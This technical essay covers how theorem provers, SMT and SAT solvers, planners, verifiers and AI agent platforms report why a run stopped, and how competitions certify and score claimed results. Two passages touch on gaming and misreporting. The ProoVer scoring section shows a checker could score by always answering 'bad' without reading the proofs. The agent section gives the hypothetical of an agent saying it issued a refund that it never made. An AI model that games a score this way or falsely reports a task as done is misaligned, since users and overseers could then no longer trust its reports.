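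The same file shows how output formats lose information. When Vampire reaches a time or memory limit, it prints a plain sentence such as "Time limit reached!" with no SZS line. In the mode for the SMT solvers' competition, it prints only "unknown" for five different reasons, including both limits and "refutation not found", even though it has the details in all five cases.

Even with a careful implementation, a CounterSatisfiable result leaves some doubt, because a user can check a proof step by step but can rarely check that no proof exists. A finite countermodel avoids this problem because the user can check it directly. When E produces only a saturated set, the user has to trust that E's rules are complete and that the code applies them correctly. Schulz believed that E was both correct and complete, but said "my belief in the former is stronger than my belief in the latter".

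### Many strategies, one status

Modern provers usually try many strategies on each problem, in turn or in parallel, and each strategy has its own ending. Under TPTP conventions, a prover should report exactly one status line, so it has to combine these endings.

In a July 2026 Vampire log from TPTP (2026), one strategy ended with "Refutation not found, incomplete strategy" a few seconds into a 180-second run. Its options restricted the clauses it could combine and the axioms it could use, which would explain the message. In another TPTP log, one strategy reached its instruction limit after 0.08 seconds and another stopped because it was incomplete.

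A proof or a countermodel from any one strategy settles the question for the whole run. Without either, a sensible rule would be to report GaveUp only if every strategy ran out of work. If even one stopped at a limit with clauses still unprocessed, more time might help, and the user should know that.

Provers don't always make clear why a run ended. In a run of E 3.3.0 recorded by TPTP, several strategies ended at 240 seconds, and E printed "Schedule exhausted" and then GaveUp. E had no more strategies to try, but 240 seconds was also the time allotted to them, so a user who sees only GaveUp can't tell whether the strategies had finished or had run out of time.

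### Keeping the reason in a separate field

SMT solvers share a language, defined in *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), in which a solver can answer "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". After "unknown", a separate command returns the reason.

The standard predefines only two reasons. "Memout" means that the solver ran out of memory. With "incomplete", the solver reports that it is incomplete for the class of formulas that includes the question. This describes the solver's limits on a whole class of formulas, whereas GaveUp describes how a particular run ended. A solver that is incomplete for a class might still have stopped on this formula only because it ran out of time. Developers have to invent their own wording to report a time limit, and support for the reason field is optional.

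After answering "unknown", a solver may still supply a model on request, but Barrett and colleagues require the model to satisfy the formulas only if the answer was "sat". A program that asks for the model without reading the answer could therefore get values that violate the constraints. After an "unknown", a program can test the values itself, since they may happen to be a solution.

cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* has nine reasons for "unknown":

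- TIMEOUT, RESOURCEOUT and MEMOUT, for limits
- INCOMPLETE, when the part of the solver that handles a particular theory is incomplete
- UNSUPPORTED, for a feature that the solver does not have
- REQUIRES_FULL_CHECK, for example if the solver has only preprocessed the problem
- REQUIRES_CHECK_AGAIN, when the solver needs another check
- OTHER and UNKNOWN_REASON

Most of these suggest what to do next. Of the two catch-alls, OTHER covers reasons not on the list, and UNKNOWN_REASON means that no specific reason is available. The difference could help the developers. Many OTHER results would suggest that the list needs another value, while many UNKNOWN_REASON results would suggest that parts of the solver aren't passing on their reasons.

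SAT solvers use far fewer status codes. SAT Competition's *Output Format* allows only SATISFIABLE, UNSATISFIABLE and UNKNOWN, and requires UNKNOWN whenever the solver can't give either of the other two. This loses less information than it would for a first-order prover. A problem with n true-or-false variables has 2^n possible assignments, so a complete solver will always reach an answer with enough time and memory. If it prints UNKNOWN, it has almost certainly hit a limit. UNKNOWN is more ambiguous from a solver that only searches by repeatedly adjusting an assignment, because such a solver can never show that a problem is unsatisfiable.

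Optimization software has a stronger reason to use two fields, because a run can hit a limit and still produce something useful. A solver looking for the cheapest delivery schedule may reach its time limit with a schedule that meets every constraint but might not be the cheapest. MathOptInterface, a common interface to optimization solvers in the Julia programming language, therefore reports why the solver stopped separately from what it can return. TIME_LIMIT with FEASIBLE_POINT means there is a usable schedule, and TIME_LIMIT with NO_SOLUTION means there is none. Among the reasons for stopping, INFEASIBLE means that no solution exists, while LOCALLY_INFEASIBLE means that the search ended without finding a solution or proving that none exists.

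With a single field, developers need a new value for every combination of outcomes. *Exit Codes* lists such values for Scorpion, a planner based on an older planner, Fast Downward. Code 2 means the planner found a plan but one component ran out of time, and code 3 means it found a plan but one component ran out of memory and another ran out of time. A single number is still practical because the operating system passes a program's exit code to the script that called it, so the script doesn't have to read any output.

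The table compares how these tools report an unsuccessful search.

| Tool | No solution exists | A limit stopped the run | The method couldn't settle it | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | "No proof found!" | "Resource limit exceeded" or "User resource limit exceeded!" | "Out of unprocessed clauses!" or "Clause set closed under restricted calculus!" | None in the manual's list |
| Vampire | CounterSatisfiable, or Satisfiable if there is no conjecture | Separate messages for time, memory and search steps | "Refutation not found" | "Unknown reason of termination!" |
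| SMT-LIB | unsat | unknown, with "memout" for memory | unknown, with "incomplete" | unknown, with the solver's own reason or none |
| cvc5 | unsat | unknown, with TIMEOUT, RESOURCEOUT or MEMOUT | unknown, with INCOMPLETE | unknown, with OTHER or UNKNOWN_REASON |
| SAT Competition | UNSATISFIABLE | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN |
| Fast Downward | 11 | 20 to 24 | 12 | None in the 10–12 or 20–24 codes |

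For E and Vampire, "no solution" means that no proof of the conjecture exists.

### When a planner may report "unsolvable"

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In 2012, the planner Fast Downward returned a non-zero exit code both when it had searched everything without finding a plan and when it had crashed or met another error. In *Revise exit status from search*, the developer rpgoldman (2012) pointed out that a script could tell these cases apart only by reading the planner's messages, which might change at any time. The list of codes that developers drew up in 2013 went further than the request, with one code for a provably unsolvable task and another for an incomplete algorithm that had found no plan.

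For years, though, the planner hardly used the stronger code. According to Scorpion's documentation, only hill-climbing search returned "unsolvable". The other searches returned "unsolved incomplete" even if they were complete and had searched everything. This never ruled out a plan that existed, but a user could waste time on a task that the planner had in effect shown to be impossible.

The planner's text messages had the opposite fault. *Newbe question about searches* (Trappmann, 2021) describes using Fast Downward on a sliding-block puzzle that has solutions of fewer than 80 steps. The best plan it found took 112. Several searches ended with code 12 and the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!", although other searches in the same run found solutions. Malte Helmert, one of the planner's developers, explained that once the planner finds a plan, it searches only for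 better ones. The exit code was right, but the message was wrong, because those searches had shown only that a particular approach couldn't find a better plan.

In February 2026 the developers set out to fix both problems. *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (gabi, 2026) proposed that the planner should work out from its own settings whether a search that finds no plan proves that none exists. The main danger comes from estimates of the distance to the goal, because the search discards a situation as a dead end if its estimate is infinite. Some ways of estimating return infinity only when the goal is unreachable, but others can return it wrongly, and the search may then discard the only route to the goal, which is the planner's equivalent of deleting "Plato is a man".

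One of the developers tested 14 configurations on a small block-stacking task that she had altered to make it unsolvable. Seven should return "unsolvable" and the other seven "unsolved incomplete". The task is the same each time, so the correct status depends only on what the configuration entitles the planner to report.

Fast Downward's check is more cautious than E's. E reports the weaker ending if it has deleted clauses, while Fast Downward does so if its settings could have made it discard something important, even if they didn't. The developers had no working check for one type of search, which runs several others in sequence, so they made the planner treat it as incomplete and print a warning. This is a sensible default because a missing check then leads to a weaker report rather than a false one.

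They also added code 13, for a task that has no solution within the user's cost limit. Without it, a user who asked for plans costing less than 42 might read "unsolvable" and conclude that no plan existed at any cost. One developer suggested replacing the misleading message with three: one for a search that merely ended without a solution, one for a task with no solution, and one for a task with no solution within the cost limit. The changes were ready for review on 25 February.

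### The solver that kept trying

A bug in the SMT solver Z3 came from confusing incompleteness with a limit. It affected the part of Z3 that splits a problem into pieces, called cubes, by assuming that certain statements are true or false, and gives the cubes to several workers to solve in parallel. Each worker has a limit on conflicts, points where its guesses contradict each other and it has to backtrack.

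If a worker uses up its budget without settling a cube, it makes sense to raise the budget or split the cube into smaller ones. After the developers rewrote this part of Z3, the workers did that for every undecided cube, no matter why it was undecided.

A tiny formula exposed the mistake. It declares two functions, a and b, that each assign true or false to every integer, and Z3 has to decide whether they can differ. They can, since a could always be true and b always false. But the part of Z3 that reasons about such functions can't settle the question, so the correct output was "unknown", with the reason "(incomplete (theory array))".

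Instead, the worker raised its budget and checked the same cube again. The budget was not the problem, so the result was the same, and the worker kept raising the budget and rechecking until the 20-second time limit. Even if the worker had detected this, it could not have ended the run properly, because the component that coordinates the workers had final states for "sat", "unsat" and errors, but none for "unknown".

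An automatic test caught the problem by comparing Z3's output with a stored copy. The stored copy had "unknown" and the new output had "timeout". If Z3 had used one word for both, the test would have passed and the only symptom would have been a slower program.

The repair adds 47 lines and removes 4. A worker now reads the reason given for an undecided result. If the reason is "max-conflicts-reached", the worker raises the budget or splits the cube as before. For any other reason, it records "unknown" and stops working on that branch. The coordinator has a new "unknown" state, which doesn't stop the other workers. A definite answer from one of them can still replace it. For example, a solution to another worker's cube also solves the whole problem.

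The repaired version gave the expected output on the test formula eight times in a row, taking about half a second each time. An AI coding agent wrote the repair and submitted it as a draft for human review.

The repair separates limits that the worker itself can raise from everything else. A retry loop needs this distinction because if the user has set a memory limit for the whole run, the worker can't change it, and trying again would fail in the same way. The repair doesn't quite separate incompleteness from resource exhaustion. A comment in the new code lists both resource limits and incomplete theories among the reasons why checking again is useless.

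The repair depends on an exact match with the text "max-conflicts-reached". If someone rewords that message, the workers will give up on cubes they could have settled with a larger budget, though the run would still end. A fixed list of reasons, like the one in cvc5, would avoid the problem.

### Adding values and changing their meaning

A longer list of status codes gives callers more information, but every change to it can break their programs. L2P, a library for planning with language models, copies Fast Downward's codes into its own source. Its copy names codes 10, 11 and 12, for unsuccessful searches, but not the new code 13.

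Grouping status codes lets a program interpret a code it doesn't recognize by its group, which a flat list doesn't allow. Fast Downward uses codes 10 to 19 for searches that ended without a plan and without an error, so a program that doesn't recognize 13 can still treat it as one of those. In the SZS tree, a program that doesn't recognize MemoryOut can look up its parent, ResourceOut.

A status code's meaning can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In a 2025 discussion with other developers, a Fast Downward developer described how this happened to the exit code for incorrect use of the planner. A new check on input files returned the same number for files with invalid content, and the developers accepted the change without much review. Much later they noticed and changed the documentation to cover both cases. By then, scripts could no longer use the exit code to distinguish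 a mistyped command from a faulty file.

Replacing a catch-all status with a more specific one can make reports wrong. A change to Isabelle's *atp problem import*, which runs Isabelle on TPTP problems, replaced the status Unknown with GaveUp. But the function that prints the status receives no information about the attempt except whether it succeeded, so it would print GaveUp after a time limit as well as after an incomplete search. GaveUp could therefore be wrong where Unknown was vague but true. Until the function also receives the reason for a failure, a catch-all is the more accurate choice.

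### When the limit changes the answer

Timeout describes a run, not the problem, so it depends on the time limit and the machine. This makes it hard to reproduce. With a 20-second limit, a run that finishes in 19 seconds one day may need 21 the next and end in Timeout.

The SMT-LIB standard has an optional setting that limits the resources a solver may use. The user gives the solver a number, which the solver converts into its own limit, not necessarily one on time. If the solver can't settle the question within that limit, it must return "unknown". The result must be the same whenever the user repeats the same commands on the same machine. A larger number should allow the solver more resources, so the solver may then find an answer where it had returned "unknown".

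In Vampire, the time limit affects the search itself. Kovács and Voronkov explain that Vampire adjusts its pace to the limit, and that it can sometimes find a proof when given less than 5% of the time it would need with no limit. It does this partly by dropping clauses that it probably won't have time to process. Dropping clauses can also make the search incomplete, so on a problem with no proof, a run that would have ended in CounterSatisfiable with no limit might end in GaveUp with one.

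The limit that stopped a run may not be the one the user set. Trappmann gave Fast Downward ten hours and was surprised when some searches ended with the code for a time limit. Helmert explained that the planner divides the total time among its strategies, so a strategy with a 1% share would have only six minutes. The code was correct for that strategy, but to use it Trappmann also needed to know that the limit was six minutes, which the exit code could not include.

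## Checking a claimed status and penalizing wrong ones

A prover with a bug can print Theorem for a false conjecture, and the status line will look exactly like a correct one. To guard against this, developers and competition organizers ask for evidence that someone else can check, and they penalize a wrong answer more heavily than no answer.

### Evidence as a separate item

Sutcliffe's 2008 paper contains a second ontology, for the data that a prover outputs along with its status. One form is CNFRefutation, a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction from clauses. Others describe models and saturated sets of clauses. The weakest is Assurance, for a prover that reports a status without supporting evidence.

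The two lists are separate, so Theorem means the same thing whether it comes with a proof or only an Assurance, and users can decide how much evidence to require. Someone testing a draft lemma may accept an Assurance, while an engineer certifying flight software would want the proof.

Under Sutcliffe's 2026 rules for CASC, the annual competition for theorem provers, the status line must arrive within the time limit, and a proof counts only if the line marking its end does too. If a prover prints Theorem after 119 seconds but is still printing the proof at a 120-second limit, it has solved the problem, but the run does not improve its ranking, which depends on problems solved with an acceptable proof or model.

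Something similar may have happened at the 2026 termination competition, where tools try to prove that a computation always ends. In slides on the results, Frohn (2026) noted "many failed certificates" in one category and wondered whether the tool Matchbox had been "killed while printing". If so, the certificates failed because they were cut short, and the claims behind them may have been correct.

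### What CASC accepts

A panel decides which solutions are acceptable. A proof has to start from formulas in the problem and end with the conjecture or a contradiction. No step may depend on itself through other steps, and every step must list exactly the formulas it uses. A program called GDV checks this structure.

The steps also have to be reasonably small. Otherwise a prover could output a single step that derives the conjecture from all the axioms, which would amount to an Assurance rather than a proof. The organizers record the largest number of formulas that any step combines, and in 2026 they started reporting an average for each prover.

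These rules cover format and structure, but they don't describe a check that each step follows logically from the formulas it lists. Structural checks are still being added. In 2026, prover developers met to discuss the question "What is an Acceptable Proof?", and the programme from TPTP (2026) lists "leaf checking" for the next year's CASC, presumably a check that the formulas at the start of a proof come from the problem.

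A model has to specify its elements and the meaning of every symbol. The panel also accepts a saturated set of clauses if every model of the set is a model of the problem. This leaves some doubt about saturation, because an incomplete prover that stops too early may end with clauses that contradict each other. Such clauses have no models, so they pass the test trivially.

A competition that requires proofs also needs to test provers for soundness. Every problem in CASC's main first-order division has a provable conjecture, so a program that always printed Theorem would never give a wrong status there. Before the event, the organizers therefore test provers in the theorem divisions on non-theorems, and provers in the non-theorem division on theorems. If a prover fails, its developers must repair it by a deadline or withdraw it.

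After the competition, the organizers run the provers on the whole TPTP library. If they find a prover unsound before they publish the competition report, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the fault did not affect the competition. This burden of proof makes sense because a bug found on one problem could have caused an unnoticed wrong answer on another. The organizers also recheck the solutions and revise the ranking if any are unacceptable.

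### Why impossibility costs more to certify

When a SAT solver reports SATISFIABLE, it can print values for the variables as evidence. The SAT Competition requires these values to make at least one literal in every clause true, so a checker only needs to go through the clauses once.

Evidence for UNSATISFIABLE has to rule out every possible assignment. With 50 variables, there are 2^50 assignments, about a quadrillion. A proof is usually much shorter than a list of assignments because one step can rule out many at once. In the earlier example with p and q, the clauses "p or q" and "p or not q" together imply p, which rules out both assignments in which p is false.

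Some formulas have no short proof of this type. A well-known example says that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Resolution, the standard method of combining clauses, can refute this formula, but the shortest refutation grows exponentially with n. Proof systems that support counting have short refutations of it.

In the competition's main track, solvers must write a proof of unsatisfiability to a file, in a format for one of three checkers: DPR, GRAT or VeriPB. VeriPB handles constraints such as "at most one of these is true", so it can check counting arguments. According to *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026), VeriPB works with a second, formally verified program called CakePB. A machine-checked proof shows that CakePB accepts only valid proofs.

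Checking proofs can take a lot of computation. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered their parallel solver Mallob in 2026, and its fastest version won the 32-core track, solving 300 problems. KIT (2026) reports that another version, which checks its proofs as it runs, did much worse overall but gives "extremely high confidence" in its results. That version also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may not account for the whole difference.

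Software verification has the same imbalance. A verifier looks for ways a program can break a rule, such as never using memory it has already released. It answers False when it has found a violation and can describe how it happens, and True to report that no violation is possible. SV-COMP, the competition for these tools, calls the supporting evidence a witness. It gives the checking programs 90 seconds of processor time for a witness to a violation and five minutes for a witness to correctness (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

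Until 2025, the time limit for checking a correctness witness was 15 minutes, the same as for verifiers. The organizers shortened it to encourage developers to produce witnesses that are much easier to check than the task is to solve. Checking still used eight years of processor time in the final round, compared with nine for verification, partly because several checkers examine each witness, so there were about 22 times as many checking runs as verification runs.

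Some tasks have no usable certificate for the negative answer. SV-COMP accepts violation witnesses in every category, but it has no supported format for correctness witnesses in several, including the memory-safety ones. In those categories, a verifier that answers True (no violation) gets full points if that matches the expected answer, even without evidence.

### Checking a proof step by step

SAT checkers can replay a proof because solver developers have agreed on a small set of rules. First-order provers use many different rules and often leave out details. *A light-weight proof checker for TSTP refutations*, by Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen, describes another approach, in which the checker turns each proof step into a small separate problem and gives it to a trusted prover. GDV pioneered this approach, and the paper's own checker, Nörgler, extends it.

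For example, one step might derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". The checker passes on the last two as axioms and the first as the conjecture. What it does next depends on the status that comes back:

| Trusted prover's status | Nörgler's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Theorem | The step is correct |
| CounterSatisfiable | The step is wrong, so the whole proof is VerifiedBad |
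| Timeout or GaveUp | The proof's correctness remains unknown |

If the trusted prover reported CounterSatisfiable instead of GaveUp after an incomplete search, Nörgler would reject a good proof.

This method doesn't work for steps that introduce a new name. From "someone is immortal", a prover may go on to "c is immortal", where c is a name for that person. This doesn't follow logically, since c doesn't appear in the first statement, but it is safe as long as c is new. If the prover used "Socrates" instead, and one of the axioms was that Socrates is mortal, it would get a contradiction from consistent axioms, so the checker has to make sure that the name is new.

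Taprogge and colleagues tested Nörgler on 1,976 proofs from Otter and a teaching prover, PyRes. They also changed parts of these proofs at random to produce 1,952 faulty ones. All but one of the configurations accepted 1,972 of the original proofs and rejected the other four. The errors in those four came from translating Otter's output into the TPTP format.

No configuration accepted a faulty proof. With E as the only trusted prover and no parallel checking, Nörgler rejected 1,845 of the 1,952 faulty proofs, the same number as GDV, and left the other 107 undecided. The best configuration ran a model finder alongside E and rejected all 1,952. It took about 55% longer on the original proofs than the same parallel configuration without a model finder, but still averaged only 0.13 seconds.

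These results probably make proof checking look easier than it is. The researchers chose Otter and PyRes because their output was well behaved, and they discarded many proofs from other provers that departed from the standard. In 84 of the proofs, Nörgler skipped steps that it could not check by this method. Whenever GDV accepted a randomly altered proof, the researchers generated another. This removed harmless alterations, but it would also have removed any faulty proof that GDV wrongly accepted and that Nörgler might have wrongly accepted too.

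Taprogge and colleagues wrote two faulty proofs that GDV accepted. The first derived a contradiction from the conjecture itself, but a proof by contradiction has to start from the conjecture's negation. In the second, one step negated an axiom and was labeled as the negation of its parent. GDV confirmed that the label was accurate, but a proof can't simply negate an axiom.

GDV's maintainers have since added checks for both errors. They have also fixed its use of the status Unknown, which GDV used to report both when it could not settle whether a proof was correct and when it had shown that the proof was wrong. Users had to read the rest of the output to find out which had happened.

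### ProoVer: a competition for the checkers

The first competition for proof checkers, ProoVer, took place alongside CASC in July 2026. Each checker received 50 valid and 50 invalid proofs, with 30 seconds per proof. The event announcement, *ProoVer-2026* (geoff, 2026), describes the invalid ones as "evil" proofs containing deliberate and tricky errors.

A checker may use an external prover on individual steps, but ProoVer's *Proof Structure* forbids using one to prove the whole conjecture again. A conjecture can be true even if the submitted proof is wrong, so a second proof wouldn't show that the first is correct. The organizers deliberately left the definition of a correct proof incomplete and made unusual cases part of the challenge. This probably suits real proofs, which don't come with a full list of possible faults, but a checker could lose points over a disagreement about what counts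 as correct.

For each proof, the checker must report VerifiedGood, VerifiedBad, Unknown or Timeout. (Unknown here means "don't know", unlike in TPTP's current list.) ProoVer awards points as follows:

| Checker's answer | Proof is bad | Proof is good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +2 | −1 |
| Good | −10 | +1 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for accepting a bad proof is ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one. That seems reasonable, since a user may rely on the bad proof, while rejecting a good one mostly wastes time.

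Suppose a checker's developer can estimate the probability p that a given proof is bad. The expected scores are:

- "Bad": 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- "Good": (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

Answering "bad" has a positive expected score if p is above 1/3, and answering "good" has one if p is below 1/11. Between these values, giving up is best. At p = 20%, for instance, "bad" loses 0.4 points on average and "good" loses 1.2.

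The scoring rewarded guessing because the entrants knew that half the proofs would be bad. A checker with no other information should therefore start at p = 50%, well above the range in which giving up is best. A program that always answered "bad" without opening the files would gain 100 points on the bad proofs and lose 50 on the good ones. Its total of 50, out of a possible 150, would beat an honest program that gave up every time. If the penalty for rejecting a good proof were 2 points instead of 1, the "always bad" program would score zero.

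Even a serious checker could score higher by guessing. When Taprogge and colleagues used Vampire as the only trusted prover, Nörgler left 93 proofs undecided, 89 of which were bad. Under ProoVer's rules, reporting all 93 as bad would have earned 174 points, while reporting them as undecided would have earned zero. But if the checker guessed, users could not tell a proof with a known error from one that took too long to check.

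The right guess also depends on how common bad proofs are. Only four of the 1,976 original proofs in the Nörgler test were faulty. In a collection like that, a program that accepted every proof would average about 0.98 points per proof, close to the maximum, without detecting any of the faulty ones. A score for statuses therefore means little unless the reader also knows the mix of cases and what a program would have scored by always giving the same answer.

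GAPT won the award for best proof checker in July, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). VaLeaDate, another checker from the same university, won an award as the most valuable benchmark contributor, according to FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). Neither announcement gives scores, so it is unclear whether any checker accepted a bad proof or how far the winner finished above the 50 points a checker could get by always answering "bad".

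### How other competitions punish wrong answers

SV-COMP sets much higher penalties. A correct True earns 2 points and a wrong True loses 32, while a correct False earns 1 and a wrong False loses 16. *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) states that Unknown scores zero. A correct answer also scores zero if it needs a witness and no checker confirms that witness.

For both answers, the penalty for being wrong is 16 times the reward for being right. A developer should therefore let the verifier give an answer only when they are more than 16/17, or about 94%, sure of it. Unlike in ProoVer, a program with no information about a task can't gain by always giving the same answer unless more than about 94% of the tasks have that answer.

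Penalties for wrong answers can push a verifier's score far below zero. In 2026, CSeq, a verifier for concurrent programs, scored −12,677 in what appears to be the concurrency category, where the maximum was 5,656. Since an answer can lose at most 32 points, CSeq must have been wrong on at least an eighth of the tasks, averaged over the four parts of the category. If it had answered Unknown every time, it would have scored zero and ranked higher.

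Good verifiers can also lose many points. ESBMC-kind earned 23,964 points across all C programs but scored −70 on a separate set of 66 concurrent programs, where a few wrong answers can cancel the points from all the correct ones. Goblint was more cautious, and seems to have earned all of its 22,673 points by showing that programs were correct rather than by reporting violations. It beat CPAchecker on True answers alone, although CPAchecker scored higher overall.

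The competition for SMT solvers is even stricter. It ranks the solvers in each division by number of errors, fewest first, and then by number of correct answers (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). A solver with one error and a thousand correct answers ranks below a solver that answered "unknown" every time.

SMT-COMP also has a ranking across all divisions. A solver that makes no errors in a division gets the square of the fraction of problems it solved. If it makes any errors, it gets −2 instead. The organizers then weight the result by the size of the division. They calculate that if a solver can solve everything in a division but might have a bug, entering it raises its expected total score when the probability of an error is below about 33%. For a solver that can solve only half the problems, the threshold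 is 11%, because success is worth 0.25 instead of 1.

The threshold for a single extra answer is much higher. If a solver has 500 correct answers and no errors in a division of 1,000 problems, one more correct answer would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.251, but an error would reduce it to −2. The extra answer would be worthwhile only if the developer were more than 99.95% sure of it.

| Answer | If correct | If wrong | Confidence needed |
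|---|---|---|---|
| ProoVer: proof is bad | +2 | −1 | 33% |
| ProoVer: proof is good | +1 | −10 | 91% |
| SV-COMP: violation found | +1 | −16 | 94% |
| SV-COMP: no violation possible | +2 | −32 | 94% |
| SMT-COMP: one extra answer in the example above | +0.001 | −2.25 | 99.96% |

These penalties work only if the organizers know the correct answer. SMT-COMP includes some problems with no recorded answer. If only one solver answers such a problem, the organizers treat its answer as correct. If two solvers with no known errors in the division disagree, the organizers remove the problem before scoring, so the wrong solver isn't penalized. As a result, the least-checked answers are often to problems that other solvers couldn't solve, where a user would most want a check.

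When a result can't be checked independently, competition organizers sometimes put it to a vote among the tools. Voting can expose a fault in one tool, but not a mistake that most of them share. In one SMT-COMP track, solvers pick out a small set of constraints that contradict each other. The organizers give this set to other solvers and accept it if more of them answer "unsat" than "sat". SV-COMP decides whether many of its witnesses are valid by a vote that requires at least two votes and 75% agreement. Developers can challenge the outcome, and the organizers drop the witness if the challenge succeeds.

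The output format can also cause a wrong answer. SMT-COMP counts an answer even if the solver then crashes, and it reads error messages along with normal output. Winterer and colleagues warn developers not to print "sat" or "unsat" by accident. The fixed phrase in the SZS status line makes this mistake less likely.

### Giving up too easily

All these rules target tools that claim too much. A prover that reports GaveUp after one second, when it would have found a proof after ten, only misses the credit for that problem. CASC's soundness tests can't detect this, and its rules don't require provers to be complete "in any sense".

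The rankings give developers a reason to solve as many problems as they can. CASC assumes that a prover missing from a division would have done worse there than the provers that entered, because "wimping out is not an option". But this pressure doesn't make the reported reason for failing to solve a problem more accurate, in CASC or elsewhere. In SMT-COMP's main track, for example, "unknown", a crash and running out of memory all score zero.

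A certificate for GaveUp would also be hard to require, because it would have to include what the prover discarded and which rules it had switched off. Developers can test for overly cautious statuses on problems where they know which status the tool can justifiably report, as Fast Downward's developers did with their unsolvable block-stacking task.

Competition organizers could look for GaveUp results on problems that other provers have solved. Those problems are solvable, but a prover may have had good reason to stop if its own method could not solve them. To show that it gave up too soon, someone would have to rerun the prover with the same settings, let it continue past the point where it stopped, and see whether it found a solution.

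## What agent software reports now when a run stops

Agent platforms have no shared list of status codes like the SZS ontology. Each company and protocol defines its own, and most of these describe what ended the loop: the model stopped calling tools, the run reached a limit, or someone cancelled it. Developers have to check separately whether the agent did the task.

### What counts as finished

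OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ends a run when the model replies with text of the type the developer asked for and makes no tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents* calls this reply the "final output".

This test checks only the form of the reply. Suppose the agent is handling a refund. If the model replies "I have refunded your order", the run ends with a final output and no error. The run ends the same way if the model writes "I'll issue the refund now" without calling the payment tool, or if it asks "Which of your two orders do you mean?"

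Anthropic's interface attaches a stop reason to every successful response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, as it stood in late 2026, lists seven values with advice on each:

- end_turn: the model ended its response by itself. Use the response.
- tool_use: the model is calling a tool. Run the tool and return the result.
- max_tokens: the response reached the developer's length limit. Raise the limit or continue the response.
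- model_context_window_exceeded: the response filled all the text the model can handle at once. Treat it as cut short.
- pause_turn: a series of tool calls on Anthropic's own servers reached its limit. Send the response back to continue.
- stop_sequence: the model wrote a string that the developer had chosen as a stop signal. Check which one.
- refusal: the model declined to respond. Read the details and try another model.

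A long run contains many responses, and a harness has to check the last one to determine how the run ended. One of Anthropic's sample loops continues while the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns any other response as the final one. The same page advises checking the stop reason every time, but a developer who copied only that loop would return a refusal or an incomplete answer as if the agent had finished.

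### A normal ending with no answer

Anthropic describes a fault in which a run ends with the stop reason end_turn but the user gets no answer. In its example, the user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678. The model calls a calculator, which returns 6912. The developer's program sends this result back to the model but adds the text "Here's the result" after it. The model may then return an empty reply of two or three tokens.

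The calculator gave the right sum, no limit ran out and no software failed, but the model's reply was empty, so the user never received the answer. According to Anthropic, the extra line sets a pattern in which user text follows every tool result, and the model ends its turn to fit that pattern. Sending the empty reply back doesn't help. The developer should remove the extra line or, as a last resort, add a new message such as "Please continue".

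The advice for end_turn is to use the response, but here the response is empty. Anthropic's sample code for handling stop reasons returns the text of an end_turn response, or an empty string if there is no text, so a program built on it would need a separate check for empty answers.

If the agent had called a payment tool instead of the calculator, the same fault could have let a refund go through without being reported. An employee who saw the empty answer might reasonably run the request again.

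In OpenAI's Agents API, a hosted service in beta (version agents=v1), each cycle of work is called a turn and ends as completed, failed or cancelled. OpenAI similarly warns that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded, so developers should inspect the output too.

### When a limit ends the run

Platforms report limits in more detail than anything else, and what the program should do next depends on which limit the run reached. If max_tokens cuts off a Claude response in the middle of a tool call, the program has to repeat the request with a higher limit, because an incomplete tool call can't be run. After pause_turn, which by default comes after 10 iterations, the program only has to send the response back unchanged. If the tools were working in a container, a temporary workspace on the server, the program must also send back the container's ID. Otherwise the next request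 starts in a new container and the agent loses its files.

OpenAI's Responses API, its general interface to its models, uses two fields, a status and a reason, much as SMT-LIB does. OpenAI's *Get a model response* lists six statuses: queued, in_progress, completed, incomplete, failed and cancelled. For an incomplete response, the second field can hold one of four reasons. max_output_tokens and max_messages mean that the response reached a limit, content_filter means that a safety filter stopped it, and steered means that it stopped because new instructions arrived. After a steered response, the server can start a successor automatically, so a program that retried every incomplete response might end up with two responses working on the same task.

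In the Agents SDK, a run that goes over its turn limit raises an error called MaxTurnsExceeded. A developer reports in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the agent seemed to have done some of the work. The developer could not retrieve the output or the last tool result, and trying again raised the same error.

The SDK also lets developers replace the error with an ordinary final output. In OpenAI's example, the replacement text begins "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." A person reading this will understand what happened, but a calling program that checks only for a final output will count the run as finished, so the developer should also record elsewhere that the run hit the limit.

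Evaluation harnesses have their own test of success, so they don't have to rely on the agent's last message, however confident it sounds. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created practice tasks for coding agents by inserting bugs that made existing tests fail. They then ran SWE-agent, a harness in which a model edits files and runs commands, with a limit of 75 steps and $2.00 per attempt. Of 17,906 attempts, 36% passed the tests and counted as resolved.

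The resolve rate alone doesn't separate the other 64% into agents that submitted a wrong fix and agents that ran out of steps. Even a status value for reaching the step limit doesn't show how far an agent had got, which an overseer would want to know before paying for another 75 steps. One agent may have written a correct fix without testing it, while another was still looking for the bug. To distinguish these cases, a harness has to record progress, such as whether the agent had found the faulty file, edited it or run the tests.

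### Task states in two protocols

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers give each other tasks. General Intelligence Systems' *Protocol Operations*, a guide to one implementation, lists eight states for version 1: SUBMITTED, WORKING, INPUT_REQUIRED, AUTH_REQUIRED, COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED and REJECTED, each with the prefix TASK_STATE_. The last four are final, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* confirms.

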